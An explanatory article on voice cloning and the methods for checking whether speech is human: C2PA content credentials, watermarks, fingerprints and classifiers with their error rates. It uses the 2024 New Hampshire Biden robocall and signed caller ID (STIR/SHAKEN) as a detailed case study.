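# Signing, Watermarking and Detection for Telling Human Speech from AI Speech

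## Voice cloning and three ways to check a voice

Voice cloning is the generation of speech that sounds like a particular person, usually from a short sample of that person's voice. Publishers use it to narrate audiobooks, people who have lost their voice to illness use it to speak in a voice close to their own, and fraudsters use it to impersonate others. In 2024 the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that scammers had targeted it in Hong Kong, where a finance employee transferred about US$25.6 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

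Three technical methods can help a listener who doubts a voice. The owner of a genuine recording can attach a digital signature to it, so that anyone can check who vouches for it. A company that sells synthetic speech can hide a watermark in the sound, so that software can later recognise the company's output. If a recording has neither, a classifier can estimate from the sound alone whether a machine produced it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of signing, watermarking and related methods, found general confusion about their purpose and limits.

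### What cloning needs and how good it is

A convincing copy of a voice used to take hours of clean recordings. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a clip of 3 to 10 seconds is now enough. OmniVoice, the open system used in its experiments, handles more than 600 languages. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes models from the Chinese company Alibaba that need three seconds of audio. Anyone may download these models under a free licence and run them on their own hardware, where no company can check or block what they generate.

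The Qwen models work much like a text generator. A tokenizer turns speech into a sequence of numbers, with sixteen numbers for each 80 milliseconds of sound in the faster of the two designs. A language model trained on over 5 million hours of speech predicts the next numbers from the text to be spoken, and a decoder turns its predictions back into sound. The software can copy the target's voice from a sample in two ways. It can reduce the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds, or it can give the model the sample itself with its transcript, and the model continues in the same voice. The smaller model produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds when it handles one request and after 299 milliseconds when it handles six at once, and both delays are short enough for a live conversation.

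*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other open systems on recordings of meetings. In each round, a listener heard the real clip and a clone speaking the same words, could replay both, and picked the one that seemed real. Listeners would pick a perfect clone in half the rounds. They picked the Qwen3-TTS clone in 35.6% of rounds with the speaker embedding and 27.0% with the sample and transcript, and no other system's clone in more than 9%.

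Only three people did the listening, with 100 pairs per system, so the gap between the two Qwen figures means little. The test was also easier than real life, because listeners could compare the clone with a genuine recording, while someone answering the phone can compare it only with their memory of the voice. Many of the clues that gave the clones away had little to do with the voice itself. The real clips had people talking in the background, breathing and microphone noise, and the speakers varied their pace.

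### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

A digital signature is a code that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. For example, when a radio station publishes an interview, its software can compute a hash of the file, a short number that would be completely different if even one bit of the file changed, and sign the hash with the station's secret key. A listener's software then computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If someone has cut a single answer from the interview, the check fails.

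The best-known use of signatures on media is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The signature covers a manifest, a block of statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when. The manifest is one way to store provenance, the record of who or what made a piece of audio, when, and how it changed.

A valid signature supports only the conclusion that the file has not changed since signing and that the holder of a particular key signed it. C2PA says in its explainer that it does not judge whether the signed statements are true. The software that reads those statements does not look for traces of AI in the sound either, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from the news industry's technical standards body. The listener still has to decide whether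 to trust the signer.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound itself, inaudible to people but readable by software. An encoder adds the signal by slightly changing the audio, and a decoder later looks for it. Some watermarks carry a payload, which is a set of bits that the decoder can read. A 16-bit payload has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify a model or a customer account but not to store a sentence. Often the payload is just a reference number for a fuller record in a database. Because the watermark is part of the sound, it can survive a change of file format that would delete a manifest.

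The drawback of that durability is that detection is statistical, so a decoder can miss a mark that is there or report one that is not. An attacker who works out the algorithm can also forge marks. Young and colleagues note that keeping the decoder secret is safer but prevents the public from checking recordings, while making it public lets attackers test their methods against it.

A fingerprint is a number computed from the sound and used to find a matching record in a database; nothing is added to the audio. A speech company might store a fingerprint of every clip it generates. An investigator can then compute the fingerprint of a suspicious voicemail and look for a match. The search can find the clip only if that company generated it. Different clips can sometimes share a fingerprint, so Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches. They consider the method useful for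 forensic work but unsuitable for verdicts shown to the public.

### Classifiers and their error rates

A classifier is a model that estimates from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic, so it needs no cooperation from whoever produced the audio. Its developers train it on many examples of human and synthetic speech. Given a voicemail, it returns a score, and the software flags the voicemail as synthetic if the score passes a chosen threshold.

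The true positive rate is the share of synthetic clips that a classifier correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags. Judging a classifier requires both. Baroudi and colleagues tested their clones on AASIST, a freely available classifier, as its developers distribute it, trained on data from 2019. On clean read speech, it flagged 39% of the Qwen3-TTS clones made from a sample and transcript, and 19% of the genuine recordings, so a flag only doubles the odds that a clip is a clone. On the meeting recordings, it flagged 1% of the speaker-embedding clones and 17% of the genuine clips, so a flag was evidence that the speech was real. On the same meetings, however, it flagged 89% of the clones from another system, XTTS-v2, whose output rarely fooled the listeners.

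A practitioner might try the classifier AASIST first, but better ones exist. One that Müller and Choong (2026) used as a reference in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* classified 94.5% of clips correctly in a test covering 138 speech systems. However, they caution that such models tend to do poorly on speech from systems not in their training data.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine speech it wrongly flags. If a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 clones and flags 50 of 1,000 genuine clips at the same setting, its equal error rate is 5%. This figure is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't account for how rare clones are. If a bank ran this classifier on 10,000 calls, ten of them from clones, it would catch nine or ten of the clones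 and also flag about 500 real customers, so only about one flag in fifty would be right.

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining misses do the most damage.

### Present marks and missing marks

Speech is either human or synthetic, and a check either finds something or does not. That gives four outcomes for each method.

| Result of the check | If the speech is human | If the speech is synthetic |
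|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | A known signer vouches for a genuine recording | An AI company openly signs its output as synthetic, or someone signs a clone as a recording |
| No signature | Most recordings, including signed ones that lost their manifest on the way | A clone that nobody signed, or one whose manifest someone removed |
| Watermark found | A forged mark, a decoder error, or a real recording that went through an AI editing tool | A cooperating generator made or altered the sound |
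| No watermark | The normal case | The generator adds no mark, or the mark did not survive |
| Classifier flags the clip | False positive | True positive |
| Classifier does not flag it | Correct pass | Missed clone |

An attacker can pass off a voice clone under a valid signature without breaking any cryptography. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from a synthetic image, takes a screen capture of it and signs the copy as a camera original with a stolen certificate. The closest equivalent in audio is to play a clone through a loudspeaker and record it on a device that signs its recordings, which can give the fake a genuine recording history. The device and time in that history may both be correct.

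An attacker can also make real material look fake. In another of their scenarios, an attacker puts an authentic photograph into an AI tool and makes a trivial edit, and the tool correctly watermarks the result. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports the picture as AI-made or AI-modified. The same could happen to a genuine recording that someone ran through a speech editor that adds a watermark. A full manifest is a better defence here than a watermark alone, since it can show which part changed.

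People most often go wrong in reading the lower row for each kind of mark. A missing mark changes the odds that a clip is fake only to the extent that clones and genuine recordings differ in how often they lack the mark. Suppose one genuine recording in a hundred carries a signature, no fake does, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a clip is fake. If the clip has no signature, that chance rises only to 10.1%, because 99 of every 100 genuine recordings also lack one.

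The absence of a watermark lowers the probability that a voice is cloned, but this effect is just as easy to overestimate. If 30% of all clones carried a readable watermark, not finding one would lower the probability of a clone from 10% to about 7%. But fraudsters choose their generator, and a freely downloadable one may not add a watermark. The share of fraudulent clones with a watermark may therefore be close to zero, in which case the absence of one is almost no evidence that the voice is human.

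If a broadcaster signed everything and only 5% of its clips lost their signatures on the way to the audience, the chance that an unsigned clip claiming to come from that broadcaster was fake would rise from 10% to roughly 69%. IPTC hopes that the absence of a signature will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA is more reluctant. Its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", and it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned material automatically counts for less. Young and colleagues worry about people who film human rights abuses with whatever device they have. These positions are compatible, because a missing signature can be useful evidence when a source is known to sign its content and still be worthless as a rule for everyone else. Today almost no source has such a habit, and Young and colleagues expect most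 files to carry no recoverable provenance until C2PA spreads.

### Files and live calls

A podcast or a voice message travels as a file that software can copy exactly and that can hold a manifest. The person checking it also has time to examine the whole clip, try more than one tool and ask an expert. The weak point is the services that carry the file, because some social media sites delete metadata during upload. IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", since many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it. If the publisher has also added a watermark or stored a fingerprint, a checker may be able to use it to find the lost manifest in a database.

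A live call has no file, and its audio stream has no place for file metadata. A codec, the method that compresses sound for storage or transmission, discards detail that the listener can do without, and the receiving phone rebuilds an approximation from what remains. A hash of the original sound would therefore not match the rebuilt version, even on a genuine call. A C2PA specification for live streaming exists, but as of July 2026 IPTC knew of no one using it in production.

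A watermark does enter the call because it is part of the sound, but it then has to survive the codec. A classifier has only the rebuilt sound to analyze, and a poor channel can cause serious errors. When Baroudi and colleagues tested AASIST on air-traffic-control radio, it flagged 99% of the genuine transmissions as fake, a higher share than for any system's clones. They attributed this to the narrow, noisy, clipped radio channel, which is very different from the studio-quality speech in the classifier's training data. Telephone lines are cleaner, and a classifier whose training data includes phone speech should do better, but any detector can have the same problem on an unfamiliar channel.

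People on a call also have little time to check a voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) observe that detection tools largely work after the fact, and that software able to monitor every call would raise privacy problems. For now the person on the line mostly has to judge by ear, and in their experiment listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time. Phone companies can sign a statement while a call is being set up, but it covers the caller's right to use the number on the screen, not the voice.

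## The New Hampshire robocall and signed caller ID

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to voters in the state. Most of the message was in a clone of President Biden's voice, which told voters to save their vote for the general election in November. When an American phone company puts a call on the network, it usually signs a statement about the caller's right to use the number shown. Thousands of these calls carried the strongest such statement, although the number belonged to someone who knew nothing about the calls.

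### Making and tracing the call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructed the scheme from emails, subpoenas and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because it is a Biden catchphrase. He emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. The magician made two versions with software on the website of the voice company ElevenLabs and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

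Kramer also needed a number to show on voters' phones, and he wanted one with a New Hampshire area code because people would be more likely to pick up. Showing a number other than the caller's own is called spoofing. It can be legitimate, as when a business shows its main line on every outgoing call. Kramer searched federal campaign finance records for the committee that was urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, and took the number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state party. The message also gave that number to anyone who wanted no further calls.

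The treasurer got the first call back from a confused recipient at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the robocalls were scheduled to start, and ten more by about 8 p.m. The last robocall had gone out at 7:12. The treasurer reported the robocalls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

Spoofed calls can be traced because each company that carries a call knows which company handed it over, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace them. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that follows those handovers backwards, identified Lingo Telecom, a Michigan provider, as the company that had put many of the robocalls on the public network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp., and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership that sells automated calls. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. Investigators could follow this chain without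 analysing the voice. Life answered the FCC's subpoena on February 7, 17 days after the calls, and Kramer publicly admitted his role on February 26.

### How a phone company signs a call

The American system for signing caller ID is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two groups of standards that define it. US rules have required most providers to use it on their internet-based networks since June 30, 2021. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gives the sequence:

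1. The originating provider, the company that puts the call on the network, considers what it knows about its customer and the number that the customer wants to show. It chooses an attestation, a signed statement of how sure it is that the caller may use the number.
2. It writes the number, its own name and the attestation level into a short record and signs the record with its secret key.
3. It puts the record into the message that sets up the call, with the address of the matching public key. Companies further along the route pass the message on.
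4. The recipient's phone company fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the attestation, with whatever else it knows about the call, to decide whether to block it or warn the customer.

A provider can give a call one of three levels, A, B or C. With an A, the provider states that it put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. With a B, it knows the customer but has not verified that link. With a C, it has no relationship with whoever started the call, which is common for calls from abroad. A provider can justify an A by having issued the number itself, or by holding evidence, such as a business agreement, that the customer may use a number from another company.

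A provider cannot sign as another company without that company's secret key. To sign calls, it needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities and must renew it periodically. The signature therefore identifies the signing provider very reliably, but whether the caller's number is right depends on how well that provider checked it.

### Lingo's A-level attestations

Lingo gave an A-level attestation to all 3,978 calls it first reported carrying. Shortly before the FCC published its case against the company, Lingo raised the figure to 13,235, more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check the new number and left it out.

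Lingo also changed its explanation. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had applied the A by accident, but in March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from 2021 in which Life certified that it would identify its customers and had a verified link to the numbers they used. The FCC rejected this defence in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). In the FCC's view, a provider cannot use a generic form to pass its whole duty to check on to the customer, and Lingo had no evidence linking Life to the treasurer's number. The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls its staff had verified.

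The FCC argued that the false A made it less likely that recipients' phone companies would block the calls or flag them as suspicious. That is plausible, but a correct attestation might not have changed much. By the definitions, Lingo could have given the calls a B, since it knew Life and had not verified the number. TransNexus sells call-signing software and publishes monthly data from the providers that use it. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), only 3.8% of calls with a B were robocalls, so a phone company that blocked every B would mostly block ordinary callers. Checking the number would have done more. It belonged to a personal mobile account with another company, US Cellular, so even a quick look should have raised the question of why a robocall firm was using it.

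Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million. In the consent decree, the FCC (2024) wrote that false attestations undermine years of work by regulators and industry on caller ID. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that Lingo must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and may give a call an A-level attestation only if Lingo itself supplied the number.

Signed caller ID would not have checked the voice even if everyone had followed the rules. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number from Lingo in his own name, Lingo could properly have given his calls an A, and voters would have heard the same fake Biden voice. The originating provider signs the record before the phone rings, so the record cannot contain anything about the sound. If a call centre had sent out a genuine recording of Biden from a number that nobody had verified, the calls would have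 deserved a B at best.

In October 2025 the FCC wrote that call authentication can help people learn whether a number is spoofed but often does not tell them who is calling. It proposed that if phone companies show customers that a call has an A-level attestation, they should also send a verified caller name. That might have helped in New Hampshire, because a robocall firm's name would have looked odd on a call in Biden's voice. But a verified name only identifies the customer placing the call, who can still play any voice.

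### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus found that 54.8% of the calls its users received from other providers in August 2026 arrived signed, the highest share since it began publishing in April 2021. The share of calls with an A has also risen from the 28.2% reported in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025).

| Attestation, August 2026 | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
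|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not account for the other 7.3 points of signed calls. Across all calls, 3.2% were robocalls, so a call with an A is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, and a call with a C is more than twice as likely. An A is least useful for calls from the providers with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, where it matters most. Among the top ten such providers, 71% of signed calls had an A.

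Large carriers do much better than the overall figure suggests. TNS (2025), another vendor of call-screening services, found that 84% of traffic between the biggest US carriers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% in a category of smaller carriers.

Old equipment explains much of the gap. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that set up calls with internet protocols. Many calls cross at least one stretch of older network, where the set-up messages have no standard place for the signed record. The record is lost there, so the recipient's phone company receives the call unsigned even if it later returns to an internet-based network. The company then cannot tell a legitimate call that lost its signature from a spoofed call that never had one. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises a round of comments to the FCC in which eight filers raised these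 older segments as a problem and five raised improper A-level attestations.

Dishonest companies can deliberately route calls over the old network to strip out their own signatures, which would otherwise lead investigators back to them. TransNexus suspects that some providers do this. If so, the signature is useful even when the attestation is false, because it ties the false statement to the company that made it. The FCC counts help with tracing among the system's main benefits.

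Illegal calls also seem to be concentrated among a few carriers. The FCC cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined, while the FCC's database lists more than 10,800 providers. One company told the FCC that providers have little reason to turn away customers who make illegal calls, since providers earn money on call volume.

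In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring each provider to make detailed checks on the companies it takes calls from, setting stricter conditions for each attestation level, and banning providers from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections. It also proposed ending the remaining extensions that excuse some providers from signing. It had counted two of these in December 2025. If the FCC adopts the checks, they will take effect no sooner than 12 months after publication. Canada has a similar signing requirement, but the British regulator Ofcom decided in February 2024 not to adopt the system.

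### What a watermark or a classifier could have added

Voice Broadcasting had a clean copy of the audio for more than a day before the calls. Kramer emailed it on Saturday, and with his permission staff there added a closing sentence with the opt-out number. They sent him an audio file at 2:34 on Sunday afternoon. If the clone had carried a watermark that Voice Broadcasting could read, or if the company had run a classifier on the file, it might have learned that the voice was synthetic.

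That would not have settled whether to place the calls. The FCC accepts that not every AI-generated call is deceptive, and a campaign could clone its candidate's voice with permission. Someone would still have had to ask Biden's campaign whether he had approved the message, and they had reason enough to ask because the president seemed to be telling his own supporters not to vote. Kramer said the company did not know about his plan.

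The calls were over in about an hour, so only an automatic check could have helped while they were going out. It would have had to work on phone-quality sound, which is harder for classifiers than a clean file. Nothing in the FCC's account suggests that any phone company analysed the audio during the calls.

After the calls, Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' speech engine had produced it. In February 2024 the magician told NBC News that this was the tool used. The analysis identified the software but not the person who had used it. A watermark with a payload could in principle have pointed to a customer account, but the FCC relied on Pindrop's analysis and the news report for the source of the clone. Emails, a payment record and the two men's statements linked the clone to Kramer.

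On Monday, the day before the vote, the White House press secretary gave the first authoritative confirmation that the message was fake and that Biden had not recorded it. People learned of this through the news, so some who had heard the call may have missed it.

### Penalties, the ruling on AI voices and fraud

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It counted 3,000 verified calls at $1,000 each and doubled the total because of the gravity of the case. It applied the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits showing a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says. A human impressionist using the same spoofed number would have broken the same law, although the FCC also treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive.

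New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer over the message itself, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

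He also lost a civil case by default because he never appeared in court. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, reported that the federal court found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws, and barred him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls nationwide. The Center Square, a news service, reported damages of $7,500 for each of three voters. Life, Voice Broadcasting and Lingo had already settled.

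The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) confirmed that this covers voice cloning and other AI-generated speech. A caller who uses such a voice needs the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and certain exempt cases, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it.

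Kramer's message was a recording, so "prerecorded" already described it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, because the FCC refused to exempt software that stands in for a human agent. The ruling does not require anyone to detect synthetic speech. In September 2024 the FCC published a proposed rule on AI-generated calls, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Ramer reported in 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation.

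Commissioners also had fraud in mind when they issued the ruling. They described parents who heard what sounded like their child saying they had been kidnapped, and grandparents whose supposed grandchild begged for money. These examples don't show how many cases there are. Any total based on complaints will miss victims who never realise the voice was cloned, and will include some people who blame AI for an ordinary impostor. The amount stolen from Arup is known, but a single case doesn't show how often such thefts happen.

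Signed caller ID gives little protection against fraud in which the caller clones a relative's voice. The caller can use a properly rented number, with a correct A-level attestation, and claim that their usual phone is lost or broken. Calling the relative back on a known number is a better check because it does not depend on the incoming number or the voice.

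## C2PA Content Credentials for recorded speech

Content Credentials let software sign the sound itself, which signed caller ID does not cover. They suit interviews, speeches, podcasts and voice messages reasonably well, because each has a finished file to sign.

Suppose a radio reporter records a 40-minute interview with a mayor, using an app that supports the C2PA standard. A producer cuts out one 30-second answer and publishes it as an MP3. The mayor denies having said it, and a listener wants to check the clip.

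### From the microphone to a signed file

When the reporter stops recording, the app computes a hash of the audio in the WAV file. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends the SHA-256 algorithm, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The app writes the hash into the manifest as a "hard binding", the standard's term for the link between a manifest and one exact file.

The manifest normally goes inside the file it describes, and adding it changes the file, so the hash leaves out the manifest's own bytes. Under the C2PA (2026) technical specification, the software reserves a block of empty space, records its position and length, hashes everything outside it, and then fills in the manifest and signature without changing the block's size. The software may also leave ordinary metadata, such as an unverified user name, out of the hash. A name or title that a media player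 displays may therefore lie outside the hash, and someone could change it without breaking the signature.

The app then adds assertions, the individual statements in the manifest. Besides the hard binding, every standard manifest needs a list of actions. For a new recording the action is "created", with a code for whether a device captured the sound or a model generated it. Time, place and device are optional. An assertion can also record where its information came from, such as a protected part of the device, the operating system or a person who typed it in. A location supplied by the phone is better evidence than one typed in by the reporter.

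The app lists all the assertions in a "claim", with a hash for each, and signs the claim with its secret key. If anyone alters an assertion afterwards, it no longer matches its hash in the signed claim. The app includes its certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the public key that verifies the signature. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to browsers.

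The certificate belongs to the app, or to one installation of it, rather than to the reporter. The core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, which C2PA's *FAQs* explains as a way to protect privacy. Some groups of users are writing extensions that add names. Without an extension, the listener learns which app signed the interview but not who recorded it.

The app can also ask a time-stamping authority to sign the current time. C2PA (2025) describes the stamp as evidence that the exact file and manifest existed at that moment. The stamp therefore sets a latest possible date for the interview but not an earliest one, since a reporter could sign a ten-year-old recording today and get today's stamp. Without a stamp, the manifest stops validating once the certificate expires. A reporter with no signal can sign offline and add the stamp later, as long as the certificate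 hasn't expired.

### Recording an edit

The producer opens the WAV file in an editing program, cuts it down to the 30-second answer, removes some traffic noise with an AI tool and exports an MP3. The hash of the original cannot match the new file. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a second manifest with a hash of the MP3 and copies the first manifest alongside it. The second manifest lists the original as an "ingredient", in this case the parent of the new file. If the producer had spliced two interviews together, the manifest would list both as components. The program adds a list of what the producer did and signs everything with its own certificate.

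C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes how a manifest can mark the exact segments of audio that an AI tool changed. A listener could then see, for example, that the tool had cleaned up only the first five seconds, which is more useful than a notice saying just that AI was used on the file.

The history still has a gap because the listener has the MP3 but not the WAV. The second manifest shows that the editing program checked the original when the producer opened it, but fully checking an ingredient requires the file itself. This gap matters particularly for speech. Even if the manifest records a cut, the listener can't tell whether the mayor's next sentence was "but of course I would never do that". If the dispute is about context, the station has to release the longer recording with that recording's manifest.

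The history also breaks if the producer uses a program without C2PA support. The station can still sign the finished MP3, but the listener then has to trust the station's software about everything that happened earlier. C2PA's guidance also allows for a publisher that deliberately removes all details of capture and editing and leaves only its own information. A newsroom might do this to hide where a source met a reporter.

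### "Valid" and "trusted"

The listener uploads the MP3 to a free checking page. The software finds the most recent manifest and checks its signature, the certificate's dates and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It hashes the audio again and compares the result with the hash stored in the manifest. It then traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it.

| Result | What the check establishes | What stays open |
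|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The clip and manifest are unchanged since signing, and an authority on an accepted list stands behind the certificate | Whether the signed statements are true |
| Valid | The clip and manifest are unchanged since signing | Who the signer really is |
| Invalid | Something in the clip, the manifest or the certificate fails the check | Whether someone tampered with the clip or a program merely converted it |
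| No credentials found | Nothing | Whether anyone ever signed the clip |

A forger would try to exploit the difference between "valid" and "trusted". Anyone can create a pair of keys and a certificate, write "City Radio News" into the certificate and sign a clone of the mayor's voice. The signature would be mathematically correct, so the clip could be marked valid, but it would not be marked trusted because no recognised authority issued the certificate. A website that showed the same green tick for both results would help the forger pass off the clone as genuine.

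The C2PA Trust List contains certificate authorities, and a signer counts as trusted when one of them issued the signer's certificate. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes this more loosely, as the signer being on the list. Checking software can accept other lists, and it may let users keep an "address book", as the specification calls it, of certificates they choose to trust. Software makers are not allowed to fill in the address book in advance. It might be more useful than the official list for an editor who gets files from the same dozen freelancers every week.

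### The conformance programme

Authorities on the C2PA trust list can issue working certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com. C2PA launched the programme on June 4, 2025, to assess products that create credentials, products that check them, and the certificate authorities themselves. The maker of a recording app fills in an expression of interest, signs a legal agreement and submits evidence, including details of how the app generates and stores its keys.

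The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two security levels, called assurance levels. A higher level means more confidence that what a product signs reflects how its maker intended it to behave. The authority that issues the certificate writes the level into it, so checking software can read it. A product's design sets its maximum level, but a particular phone can get a certificate with a lower one. *Raising the bar for trust*, also from the Initiative, reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level and links that level to protection in hardware.

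The level therefore indicates how hard it would be to steal the recorder's key or tamper with its software, but not what was in front of the microphone.

By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned buyers that there was a queue. C2PA has not broken the 54 products down by medium, so the number that can sign audio could be small.

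These figures seem inconsistent with C2PA's larger ones. C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the standard in February 2026 and wrote that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. By July it described more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates as supporting the standard, which is a much weaker claim. Some of the difference may come from products that work but have not passed, since a maker can declare that its own product meets the specification. C2PA advises buyers of such products to ask for a demonstration, including proof that other companies' tools recognise the result. The figure of 31 companies is the better guide for the mayor's clip, because a listener will see the word "trusted" on the screen only if the clip was signed with a conforming product.

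### Audio formats, live video and devices that sign

Version 2.4 of the standard supports MP3, WAV and AIFF, which cover most podcasts and studio recordings. Version 2.3 added OGG Vorbis, another compressed format. A credential usually adds only some kilobytes to a file.

The standard also covers live video, which has no finished file to hash. A streaming service cuts the broadcast into short segments, and the specification gives two ways to sign them. The simpler one puts a full manifest in every segment. In the other, which the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes, the stream opens with one full manifest that contains temporary "session keys". Each later segment carries only a small signature made with one of those keys, and the viewer's player checks the signature and a hash of the segment.

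The second method adds less data to the stream. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that an engineer's trial system added 0.56%, against about 5% in earlier work with a manifest in every segment, measured on streams below 1.5 megabits per second. Speech alone needs much less data than video, so repeated manifests would take up an even larger share of a talk-radio stream. The method was still a proof of concept in February 2026, and it needs a player that receives whole segments and can check them.

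Signing at the moment of capture is much further along for pictures than for sound. The Pixel 10 signs photographs. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a service for photographers, covered only still images as of December 2026. Sony also makes a professional video camera that adds credentials, which the BBC tried in 2025. Parnall and Halford (2025) reported in *Content Credentials* that the camera gave the broadcaster its first video with credentials from source. Such a camera is probably the nearest thing in professional use to a voice recorder that signs its recordings, because C2PA tells implementers not to exclude from a video's hash anything that could alter its picture or sound.

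The clearest offer for sound without pictures comes from Truepic, which sells signing tools. Truepic's *Devices & hardware* advertises "secure capture of photos, videos, and audio" as a kit for other companies to build into their products, but a reporter can't buy it in a shop. None of the phones and cameras described here signs an ordinary voice memo. Developers could therefore build the app in the mayor example, but few reporters are likely to have one.

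A station is more likely to add its first signature when it exports the finished programme. This signature still helps against someone who later fakes a clip and attributes it to the station, but it doesn't show that the recording was genuine when it reached the station, which is what the mayor disputes.

### How clips lose their credentials

Listeners may be unable to check the manifest because it is often lost before the recording reaches them. C2PA acknowledges that platforms without support for the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials. Social media services make their own versions of each upload, at a different size or quality, so the manifest's hash no longer matches. Exporting the file from a program that discards metadata, or recording it from the screen, also produces a copy without a valid manifest.

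If a podcast host drops the manifest, the listener sees no credentials, as with nearly every other clip. If the host recompresses the audio but keeps the old manifest, the check fails, and a genuine clip looks as if someone has tampered with it. C2PA's deployment guidance recommends treating "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously, without distinguishing between them. But the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts write in *Content Credentials* (2025) that missing provenance should not automatically count against a file.

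Some platforms keep or display credentials, including LinkedIn, YouTube and the US Defense Department's media service, according to C2PA. The network company Cloudflare can preserve credentials when it resizes images if the website's owner turns that option on, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a software vendor's blog post. The post distinguishes credentials, which travel with a file, from the AI labels that YouTube and Meta show on their own services. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, published in October, describes the British government's own trial.

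Those are mostly announcements by the organisations involved. In the best-known outside test, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign of the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. The test did not cover audio files, and it is more than a year old, so some platforms may have improved since. It is still better evidence than a membership list, because a company can sit on the steering committee while its upload system deletes manifests.

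### Correct signatures on false recordings

Stripping a manifest leaves a listener with no information. It is worse when the software reports "trusted" and the recording is still false.

The easiest way to get valid credentials for AI speech is re-recording, such as playing a clone of a mayor's voice through a loudspeaker into a signing app. The certificate may even have the higher security level. Every statement in the manifest is true, because the app did capture the sound from a microphone, but a listener may wrongly take "captured by a device" to mean "spoken by a person". The core standard doesn't identify the person holding the phone, so the forger risks little more than losing the phone's certificate.

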